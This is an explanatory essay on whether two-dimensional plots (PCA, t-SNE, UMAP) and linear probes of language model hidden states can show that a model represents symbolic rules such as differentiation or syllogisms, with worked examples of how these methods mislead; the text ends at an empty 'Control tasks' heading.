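# Whether dimensionality reduction and linear probes reveal symbolic rules in language model representations

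## What it means for a model to represent a rule

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and researchers study these vectors to find out what a trained model has learned. Two methods are popular because they are simple and need little computation. Dimensionality reduction, with algorithms such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, maps each vector to a few coordinates, usually two, so that a plot shows which vectors lie near each other. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label, such as the language of a sentence, from the vectors alone. If the vectors for different rules of mathematics or logic fall into separate clusters, or if a probe can tell the rules apart, how strongly this supports the claim that the model represents the rules depends on what one means by "represent" and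 "rule".

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Older word-embedding models gave every word a single fixed vector (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*), so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which are networks with many layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens (in most language models, only earlier ones). A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. In LLaMA-2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

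The last step turns a vector into a prediction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write it as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector that the model has computed for the text x, and γ(y) is a vector that it stores for each candidate next word y. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more probable the word. Whatever the model has worked out about x can affect the next word only through λ(x).

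Some research on rules studies *latent codes* rather than hidden states. A latent code is a single vector that an encoder produces for a whole sentence or formula. In *Multi-Operational Mathematical Derivations in Latent Space*, for instance, Valentino, Meadows and colleagues (2023) trained several types of network to turn a mathematical expression into a vector of 300, 512 or 768 numbers. In a language VAE (a variational autoencoder for text), the encoder produces a probability distribution over latent codes, and a decoder generates text from a sample. A researcher studying hidden states has to choose a token and a layer, and a finding at one layer may not hold at the next. Using a latent code largely avoids this choice because there is only one per sentence.

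### Two rules, and what makes them symbolic

Differentiation turns a function into its rate of change. For example, log K becomes 1/K, and 8 sin u becomes 8 cos u. Both examples come from *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (2025), in which Zhang, Valentino and colleagues tried to build such rules into latent codes. They also worked with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The best known has the medieval name Barbara: all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C. Every sentence in a syllogism has one of four forms, which logicians name by letter. These letters are unrelated to the ones that stand for terms.

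| Form | Name | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | universal affirmative | All A are B |
| E | universal negative | No A are B |
| I | particular affirmative | Some A are B |
| O | particular negative | Some A are not B |

Barbara consists of three sentences of form A. It is one of 24 valid patterns in the data that Zhang and colleagues used. Its code in that data is AA1, where AA gives the forms of the two premises and 1 gives the arrangement of the terms.

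The syllogism Barbara is valid whatever its terms stand for. "All dogs are fish, all fish are plants, so all dogs are plants" is a valid argument, although all three sentences are false. Someone who has the rule can therefore apply it to terms they have never met, which distinguishes knowing a rule from remembering a list of cases. Someone who has only memorized that the derivative of log K is 1/K can't use that to differentiate log(3K + 1).

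Applying a rule also requires keeping track of which item plays which role, usually called variable binding. Valentino and colleagues give the expression u + cos(log(−z + o)). Its derivative is 1 if u is the variable and sin(log(−z + o))/(−z + o) if z is, so the same symbols yield different answers depending on their roles. Similarly, "all dogs are mammals" and "all mammals are dogs" contain the same words in different roles. Finally, rules compose, meaning that one step can take the output of another as its input. Differentiating 8 sin u twice gives −8 sin u, and the conclusion of one Barbara syllogism can serve as a premise of the next.

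Researchers were already debating in the 1980s whether neural networks can represent symbolic rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared "Classical" models of the mind, which operate on structured symbolic expressions, with connectionist models, which are networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. They granted that networks can show rule-like regularities in their behaviour and can compute virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. Their objection was about internal representations. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can entertain one thought can entertain others with related contents. For example, a mind that can think that all dogs are mammals can also think that all mammals are dogs. They took this as strong evidence that mental representations have parts that combine as words do in a sentence,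 though they allowed that a network might implement such a symbolic system. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper, presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbolic system out of a network, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

For language models the second horn is the interesting one, since it concedes that a network could contain symbolic structure. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, had proposed a way to do it. Suppose that a network encodes "all dogs are mammals" by adding a vector for "dog" to a vector for "mammal". The sum is the same for "all mammals are dogs", and the binding is lost. Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector and multiplies every filler by its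 role before adding:

dog ⊗ subject + mammal ⊗ predicate

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, a grid that holds the product of each entry of one vector with each entry of the other. The two sentences now have different codes. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the grid by the "subject" vector gives back "dog" exactly. The grid encodes the full structure, though no single number in it stands for a word or a role. Ordinary language models are not built with this scheme, so whether training produces something like it is an empirical question. Behaviour alone will not answer it, given what Fodor and Pylyshyn granted about the mappings that networks can realise.

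### Three claims

"The model represents differentiation" can mean any of the following.

1. The rule's label is decodable. Given a vector, a classifier can tell that the operation is differentiation and not, say, integration.
2. The representation is organised as a rule. The same structure relates inputs to outputs across new contents, and it still holds when one step follows another.
3. The model uses that structure to compute its answer.

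*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes forming a representation from using it. Its definitions apply to a given model, location in the model, feature and distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some matrix W and offset b make W·emb(x) + b predict the feature with an expected error below a stated tolerance, where emb(x) is the vector for input x. The model uses the representation if changing the vector in a specified way changes the output as a real change in the feature would. These definitions have no counterpart to claim 2. A feature such as "this text is in French" hardly needs one, but a rule does because it maps inputs to outputs.

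A bare label can satisfy claim 1 without satisfying claim 2. Valentino and colleagues work with six operations, and one version of their system represents each operation as a one-hot vector of six numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A probe on that vector would identify differentiation every time, but the vector only names the operation and contains no information about how to perform it. Anything the system has learned about calculus must be in the networks that encode expressions and in the layer that combines the label with the encoded premise. Similarly, the encoder in the language VAE of Zhang and colleagues receives the rule along with the premise and the conclusion, so clusters in its latent codes could come from the name of the rule alone. Zhang and colleagues also define reasoning rules as memorised input-output patterns and set aside composition and generalisation, so their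 "rule" is weaker than a symbolic rule in the sense above.

A toy code illustrates claim 2. It stores each function of the form a sin u + b cos u as the two numbers (a, b). The derivative is a cos u − b sin u, so differentiation sends (a, b) to (−b, a), a quarter turn of the plane. For example, 8 sin u is stored as (8, 0). One turn gives (0, 8), which is 8 cos u, and another gives (−8, 0), which is −8 sin u. A single matrix differentiates every function of this form, including those nobody has tried, and applying it twice gives the second derivative. The code is therefore organised as a rule, though only over a tiny domain. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a comparable standard for logic: the same internal operators and predicates should appear across different logical rules and combine to form them. The paper reports no results yet from its experiment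 on that point.

Suppose that a model has this tidy code in one of its layers but takes its answers from a table of memorised derivatives stored elsewhere. Claim 2 still holds, but claim 3 fails because overwriting the two numbers does not change the model's answer.

A successful intervention on a label is evidence that the model uses the label, but the model may not have a rule for the operation it names. Suppose a model has memorised a table of derivatives and a table of integrals, and a label selects between them. Switching the label from "differentiate" to "integrate" changes the answer as predicted, but the model cannot differentiate or integrate a function that is missing from the relevant table.

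### Why researchers expect simple methods to work

A linear probe can only find simple arrangements of vectors. The reason to expect such arrangements is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its vectors. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". This pattern does not hold reliably across analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

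Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, differ by parallel vectors. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the model's representation changes the concept in the output, for instance from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone. They prove that the three coincide under a particular way of measuring angles between vectors, and support this with experiments on LLaMA-2. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the directions. In their simplified mathematical model of text, next-token prediction and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps) together favour linear representations. The theory does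 not yet justify most of the probing that cites it. Lee and colleagues point out that both sets of theorems cover only the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the three notions also involve different mathematical objects. Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix A turns every hidden state h into Ah, and a difference v between two hidden states into Av. A probe's weight vector w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀh. Since differences and weight vectors transform differently, a probe's weights do not by themselves determine which vector to add to change the model's behaviour.

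The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including circles for the days of the week and spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported, but we can't infer from it that a particular feature is a direction. A linear probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on how the feature is described. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

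Rules are a harder case than any of these features because a direction can mark that an operation is present without carrying it out. A linear probe can therefore succeed by detecting only a label, and it can also fail when the rule is perfectly organised. In the toy code above, one matrix produces both the step from 8 sin u to 8 cos u and the step from 8 cos u to −8 sin u, but the two steps point in different directions. If each vector held a function and its result side by side, no linear classifier could separate differentiation from integration without error, because reversing all the signs in a pair gives another pair of the same kind.

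Syllogisms raise a related difficulty because they depend on how concepts include one another. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) argues that directions alone offer little insight into inclusion, and proposes treating a concept as a region bounded by several attribute directions. "All A are B" then means that region A lies inside region B. The syllogism Barbara ("All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C") follows almost immediately, since a region inside B is also inside anything that contains B. Xiong finds evidence for this structure in tests on WordNet, a database of word meanings, though the tests use a graded score of inclusion rather than strict containment. They also cover only relations the model has already learned, such as that between dogs and mammals. To represent a syllogism, a model would need the same containment among terms that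 the premises may have just introduced, or may relate in a way the model has learned is false.

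## What two-dimensional plots preserve and distort

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can reduce the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to two coordinates for plotting, which discards most of the data. PCA keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP preserve which vectors are near neighbours but lose most other distances.

### PCA and the variance it leaves out

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from n vectors x₁, …, xₙ with mean μ. Their covariance matrix is

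C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Projecting the n vectors onto a unit vector u gives n numbers with variance uᵀCu. PCA picks the u that maximizes this variance. Because uᵀu = 1, the gradient of uᵀCu at the maximum must be a multiple of the gradient of uᵀu, so Cu = λu and u is an eigenvector of C. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀCu = λ, so the variance along u is its eigenvalue. The first principal component, u₁, is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second, u₂, has the next largest eigenvalue and is orthogonal to u₁. A PCA plot gives each vector x the coordinates u₁ᵀ(x − μ) and u₂ᵀ(x − μ).

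The "variance explained" by the plot is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The average squared distance between two vectors is twice the total variance, so a plot that explains 80% of the variance keeps 80% of the average squared distance. Pairs that are far apart dominate this average. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced t-SNE, accordingly describes PCA as a method that keeps dissimilar points apart but often fails to keep similar points together when the data lie on a curved surface. Projection cannot lengthen distances, so a gap in a PCA plot is at least as wide in the original space, but groups that overlap in the plot may be separate in that space.

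Suppose hidden states vary along three independent axes. Two axes reflect the topic of the text and have variances of 9 and 1. The third reflects the rule. Vectors for differentiation average +0.5 on it, vectors for integration average −0.5, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.1. With equally many vectors in each class, the variance on the rule axis is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. Because the axes are independent, C is diagonal and the principal components are the axes. The plot shows only the two topic axes, which account for 10/10.26 = 97.5% of the variance, so colouring the points by operation would show two completely mixed clouds. Yet a linear classifier that checks the sign of the third coordinate misclassifies a vector only when it lies more than five standard deviations from its class mean, which happens about three times in ten million.

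This kind of failure is quite possible with hidden states in real models. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed 11 models as they processed abstracts of scientific papers. Often fewer than 10% of the components held 90% of the variance. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 10% is about 410 components, and a plot shows only two. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the leading components capture the broad subject, such as physics, while components with less variance may carry finer content, such as whether the abstract concerns fluid dynamics. The operation that someone applies to a formula could easily be part of that finer content.

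### How t-SNE and UMAP draw neighbourhoods

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, turns distances into probabilities. The probability that the vector xᵢ would pick xⱼ as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of xᵢ extends. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of p(·|i) in bits. A vector with 30 equally probable neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial probability. The algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until p(·|i) has the chosen perplexity, which makes σᵢ small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities.

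Next, t-SNE averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, and defines a similar quantity for the positions y in the plot:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

It starts from random positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

This objective penalises t-SNE much more for separating neighbours than for placing distant points together. If p is 0.1 for a pair of neighbours and the plot separates them so that q is 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum. If p is 0.01 for a distant pair and the plot places them close together so that q is 0.1, the pair subtracts 0.02 from the sum, and the only penalty is that less of q remains for other pairs.

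The formula for q falls off more slowly with distance than the Gaussian in p. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between high-dimensional points. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but not in two. The slower fall-off lets t-SNE place moderately distant points much farther apart than they really are, which opens gaps between groups. Early on, the algorithm also multiplies every p by a constant (4 in the original paper) to make clusters tight and widely separated.

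UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also works from neighbours, but McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, build a graph instead of a probability distribution. Each vector xᵢ has links to its k nearest neighbours, with weights exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ). Here dᵢⱼ is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always receives the full weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k. It merges the weights a and b in the two directions into w = a + b − ab, and then arranges the points so that the corresponding weights v in the plot give a low cross-entropy, summed over pairs:

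w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

The second term directly penalises placing unlinked points close together, which t-SNE discourages only through the denominator of q. The user chooses k and a minimum spacing between points in the plot. McInnes and colleagues regard the spacing as essentially aesthetic. They claim that UMAP arguably keeps more of the large-scale layout than t-SNE, but advise against using UMAP when that layout is the main interest. They warn that UMAP's axes have no meaning, whereas PCA's axes are directions in the original space.

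| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | Never longer than the originals, often shorter | Lost | Lost |
| Neighbourhoods | Neighbours stay close, but distant vectors may land among them | Kept as far as a plane allows, at a scale that depends on perplexity | Kept as far as a plane allows, at a scale that depends on k |
| Cluster sizes | Kept along the two plotted directions | Evened out | Largely evened out |
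| Gaps | Real where visible, but easily hidden | Unreliable in width | Unreliable in width, though the broad layout may survive |

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, use artificial data to show how t-SNE can distort cluster sizes and the distances between clusters. When one cluster was ten times as dispersed as another, t-SNE drew both at about the same size. They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced the layout well, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried reproduced the layout well.

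Neighbour methods can sometimes find what PCA misses. In the three-axis example with 500 vectors per operation, a vector near the centre has about 70 others of its own operation within a distance of 1, and few of the other operation. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE should separate the two operations. With 50 vectors per operation, there are only about seven such neighbours, so a neighbourhood of 30 mixes the operations and the separation may disappear. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE to reduce computation, and t-SNE then cannot recover a rule that lies outside the retained components. Van der Maaten and Hinton, for example, first reduced all their data to 30 dimensions.

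### Clusters and curves that mislead

The same emphasis on neighbours can produce clusters that are not in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. t-SNE arranged them in pronounced clumps at perplexity 2 and spread them evenly at perplexity 30. A researcher who adjusts the perplexity until structure appears would choose the wrong plot. UMAP with a small k has the same weakness, which McInnes and colleagues compare to people seeing constellations among the stars. They advise particular care with small, noisy samples.

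The random starting positions can also change a t-SNE plot. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 on points along a knotted loop. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked identical apart from rotations and reflections.

Even with more data and a sensible perplexity, t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to 0 can give exactly the same t-SNE plot as data with well-separated clusters. The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each vector, let a be the average distance to the others in its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The vector's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the average over all vectors lies between −1 and 1, with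 values near 0 meaning almost no separation.

This follows from the formula for p(j|i). Adding a constant K to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−K/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose each vector is at distance 1 from the others in its cluster and distance 3 from those in the other cluster, which gives a silhouette score of 2/3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to about 31.64 and 31.76. The score drops to 0.004, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

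The clusters are not necessarily artefacts of t-SNE. Adding K to all the squared distances leaves each vector's nearest neighbours unchanged and is equivalent to giving every vector some noise in a direction of its own. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such noise can be useful. But the plot doesn't show how strongly the clusters are separated. When all the distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data, tiny differences can determine the whole plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, altered the squared distances by about 1%, and obtained strikingly different t-SNE plots from different alterations. Their preliminary experiments with UMAP showed similar instability.

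Real clusters can vanish from a t-SNE plot too. In one experiment, 400 points formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Adding a single point at the mean of all 400 destroyed the clusters in the t-SNE plot, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The PCA plot barely changed. Another experiment used vectors that RoBERTa, a language model, had computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points chosen to disrupt the clusters could halve the t-SNE plot's silhouette score, but adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor place to look for a few examples that a model represents unusually.

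PCA can also produce artefacts when the data have a natural order, as token positions, layers and numbers do. In a random walk through a space of many dimensions, each vector equals the previous one plus an independent random step. The walk's coordinates on the kth principal component are close to a multiple of cos(πkt), where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and that component explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components therefore explain about 61% and 15%, and plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Random drift alone can therefore produce a smooth arch in a plot that captures 76% of the variance. If the last items also resemble the first, the leading components can form a sine and cosine pair, which plots as a circle. A circular plot of a model's vectors for numbers is therefore evidence of cyclic similarity, but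 it doesn't show that the model calculates with angles.

A real cluster can also come from something other than the rule. Differentiating u sin u gives a longer expression, sin u + u cos u, and differentiating u + 3 gives a shorter one, 1. If one operation tends to produce longer expressions than another in a dataset, vectors that reflect length will cluster by operation. Vocabulary has the same effect in syllogisms. Sentences of form E contain "no" and those of form O contain "not", so even an average of word vectors, which ignores word order, could separate them from forms A and I. Length and vocabulary are *confounds* here, properties that vary with the rule and could explain the cluster.

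### PCA and UMAP inside GPT-2 and LLaMa

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) applied both methods to GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B while the models processed passages from books published before 1919. Each Transformer layer adds two outputs to the hidden state, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. In the middle layers of both models, attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions of the plots.

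The PCA plots alone would be weak evidence of a separation between parts of the network because Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over passages before projecting them. For GPT-2 they used 128 passages, and averaging over that many independent passages shrinks the random variation between them by a factor of √128, or about 11. Two clouds that overlap heavily can then look like separate groups. But the UMAP plots showed 500,000 unaveraged vectors, and the separation appeared in every run. Although this separation is not between rules, it matters for plots of rules because vectors pooled from several layers or components may separate by origin and hide any differences between rules.

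Vector length also affected the plots. In both models, the first token's hidden state was far longer than the others in the middle layers. A few such vectors can dominate PCA, so Ning and colleagues often left them out. Hidden states also lengthen towards the later layers, and in a plot of all the layers this growth obscured everything else. Dividing each vector by its length brought out a gradual progression from layer to layer. Some of that progression would appear even if the layers added random vectors, because PCA turns a random walk into a smooth arch. Scaling mattered less in other plots. Attention and MLP outputs separated with or without it, and when token positions were plotted, it barely changed GPT-2's plot and made LLaMa's slightly clearer.

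They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place, and did not compare the result with a centred version. Without centring, PCA uses C + μμᵀ instead of C, so a direction in which all the vectors share a large offset can come first even if they don't vary along it. In the three-axis example, suppose every vector also has the value 5 on a fourth axis. That axis has variance 0 but mean square 25, which exceeds 9. Uncentred PCA would plot it first, with every point at 5, and leave one of the two topic axes out of the plot.

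UMAP's main pattern was stable in repeated runs, but other features were not. Some of the LLaMa plots contained outliers so distant that they squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. This happened almost every time Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, and a day of adjusting the settings did not fix it. They traced some of the outliers to punctuation and formatting. Even where the main clusters are reliable, points can appear close together in a UMAP plot when their original vectors are not. Two of these outliers, from different passages, nearly overlapped in the plot although their original vectors were almost at right angles (cosine about 0.08).

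### Checking a plot

A researcher who sees rules form clusters in t-SNE or UMAP can first repeat the plot with several random seeds and a range of perplexities (for t-SNE) or neighbour counts (for UMAP). Clusters that appear only at perplexity 2, or only in one run, are probably artefacts. Stable clusters still need a test on the original vectors, because t-SNE can exaggerate the same weak separation in every run.

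The silhouette score is a natural choice if the researcher computes it from the original vectors, not the positions in the plot. It measures how strong the clusters are, but a low score doesn't mean the rule is absent. In the three-axis example, the score by operation is only about 0.05 because topic dominates the distances, yet a classifier can tell the operations apart almost perfectly. Saglam and colleagues left out two-dimensional plots because, they said, such plots often distort the geometry. They instead fitted linear classifiers to the full vectors for each of the 15 pairs among six scientific subjects. In the last layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the classifiers separated all 15 pairs without error. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they separated none perfectly, though their accuracy averaged 96.7%.

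Shuffling the labels shows what separation score to expect by chance. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP do not use labels, so shuffling leaves every point in place and changes only its colour. The researcher recomputes the score after each of, say, 1,000 shuffles and counts how many reach the real score. If the real plot was the best of 20 settings, the researcher also has to pick the best of those 20 for each shuffle. If the model was trained on the rule labels, the shuffle has to come before training, because otherwise the clusters may only reflect those labels. Clusters due to a confound such as text length will still pass this test, because shuffling breaks the label's link to length as well as its link to the rule.

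Comparison with an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights, can help show whether clusters come from training or from the input. The untrained model's vectors already differ between texts with different words or lengths. If differentiation and integration form equally clear clusters in this model, the input alone can explain them, and the plot is no evidence that the trained model learned a rule. If the clusters appear only after training, the model has learned something that separates the two groups, but this could still be a difference in vocabulary or subject that training made more prominent.

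## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe uses the labels and the full vectors, so it can separate the vectors for two rules even when they form no clusters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which compares probes with cluster analysis on image classifiers, notes that a probe can divide data even when their density is uniform. But in a space with enough dimensions, a probe can also separate vectors by labels that are unrelated to them.

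### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Their probe turns a hidden state h into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights per label, b has one number per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores s₁, …, s_K into the probabilities exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Logistic regression chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. The model's own weights stay frozen. The cross-entropy is a convex function of W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With two labels the formula reduces to

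p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

and the probe depends on h only through the single number wᵀh. The boundary between the labels is the hyperplane where wᵀh + b = 0.

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on vectors that the probe did not see in training. It needs a baseline, because when one label is much more common than the others, always predicting that label gives high accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports that a linear probe trained on GPT-2 to predict whether two phrases refer to the same thing was right 81.2% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 78.3%.

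Another common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random example with the label gets a higher score than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on b. If moving from formulas about physics to formulas about finance raises every score by 10, the probe may classify every example as "differentiation" and be right about half of them, while its AUROC remains 1 because the ranking has not changed.

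A *difference-of-means probe* requires no optimisation. It sets w to the average vector for one label minus the average vector for the other, and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. This method ignores how much the vectors vary in each direction. In the earlier example, topic has variances of 9 and 1 along two axes, and the rule shifts a third axis by only ±0.5. With 50 examples per operation, the averages typically differ by about 0.6 on the first topic axis by chance. The resulting probe would be right on only about 61% of new examples, whereas logistic regression would give the topic axes little weight and make almost no errors. With 5,000 examples per operation, the difference-of-means probe would reach about 99%.

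### Why training accuracy proves nothing in high dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 750 labelled examples, each with a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. The researcher appends a 1 to each hidden state, so that b becomes one more weight, and stacks the results into a matrix H with 750 rows and 5,121 columns. If the rows are linearly independent, the equation Hv = y has a solution v for every list y of 750 labels, each +1 or −1. Each solution is a probe with 100% training accuracy, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

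Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings a linear classifier can fit in general. For N points and a classifier with D adjustable weights (D = d + 1 for a probe with an offset in d dimensions), the number is

C(N, D) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᴰ⁻¹ (N−1 choose k)

provided that the points are in *general position*. For a probe with an offset, this means that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling that the classifier can fit extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, and forcing the hyperplane through that point uses up one weight. Therefore C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1), and the formula follows.

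When N is at most D, the sum equals 2ᴺ⁻¹ and the classifier can fit all 2ᴺ labellings. When N = 2D, it can fit exactly half of them. For large D the change is abrupt, and random labels are almost always separable with slightly fewer than 2D examples and almost never with slightly more. In 5,120 dimensions, the change occurs at 10,242 examples, far more than many studies of rules have.

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same sum as an upper bound for any set of points, whether or not they are in general position. For 750 latent codes of 32 numbers each, the bound implies that a linear classifier can fit at most about one labelling in 10¹⁶⁹. A perfect fit would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the labels and the codes are related, though something other than the rule could explain the relation. Lower training scores can still be misleading, because a linear probe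 fitted to random labels by least squares would get about 58% of these 750 training examples right.

Real data need not be in general position. As *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains, if all the points lie in a smaller subspace, the dimension of that subspace limits what a linear probe can separate. Two identical vectors with different labels are inseparable in any number of dimensions. Saglam and colleagues found that most of the variance in language models' hidden states lies in a few directions, but this does not limit a probe in the same way, because the probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the vectors barely vary. 750 hidden states may therefore still be separable in every possible way. Penalising large weights makes this harder, which is one reason researchers regularise their probes.

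Held-out accuracy solves the problem of random labels, since a probe that has fitted random binary labels will get only about half of the new ones right. Held-out accuracy still has sampling error, and with 150 test examples the standard error around 50% is about 4 percentage points. If a researcher tests 40 layers and reports the best, that accuracy would be nearly 59% on average by chance alone, assuming the layers' results were independent. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set removes this bias.

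### Labels that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can also fail when a vector determines the label. Let a be 1 if the first premise of a syllogism is negative and 0 if it is affirmative, and let b be the same for the second premise. The label is whether exactly one premise is negative, which is the *exclusive-or* of a and b.

| a | b | Exactly one negative? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
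| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or of two bits, a and b. The probe gives the score w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The scores of the two "yes" cases add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two "no" cases. To classify all four cases correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four right, for example by answering "yes" whenever a + b exceeds 0.5. Of the 16 ways to label these four points, a linear classifier can fit all except exclusive-or and its reverse. This matches Cover's formula, which gives C(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings.

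Ordinary probes do even worse. If the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero, so logistic regression gives every case a probability of one half. A difference-of-means probe also fails, because the points for each label have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). Adding the product ab as a third coordinate lets a linear probe separate the labels, because a + b − 2ab is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

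The same difficulty arises in the toy code for calculus, where no linear probe can tell differentiation from integration without error. For a function (a, b) and a result (c, d), the quadratic expression ad − bc separates the two operations. It equals a² + b² when the result is the derivative (−b, a) and −(a² + b²) when the result is the integral (b, −a). A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a rule is absent.

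A more flexible probe, such as an MLP, can compute products like these from its input. But if the probe has to multiply a by b, the researcher may be crediting the language model with a computation that the probe performs.

### Control tasks

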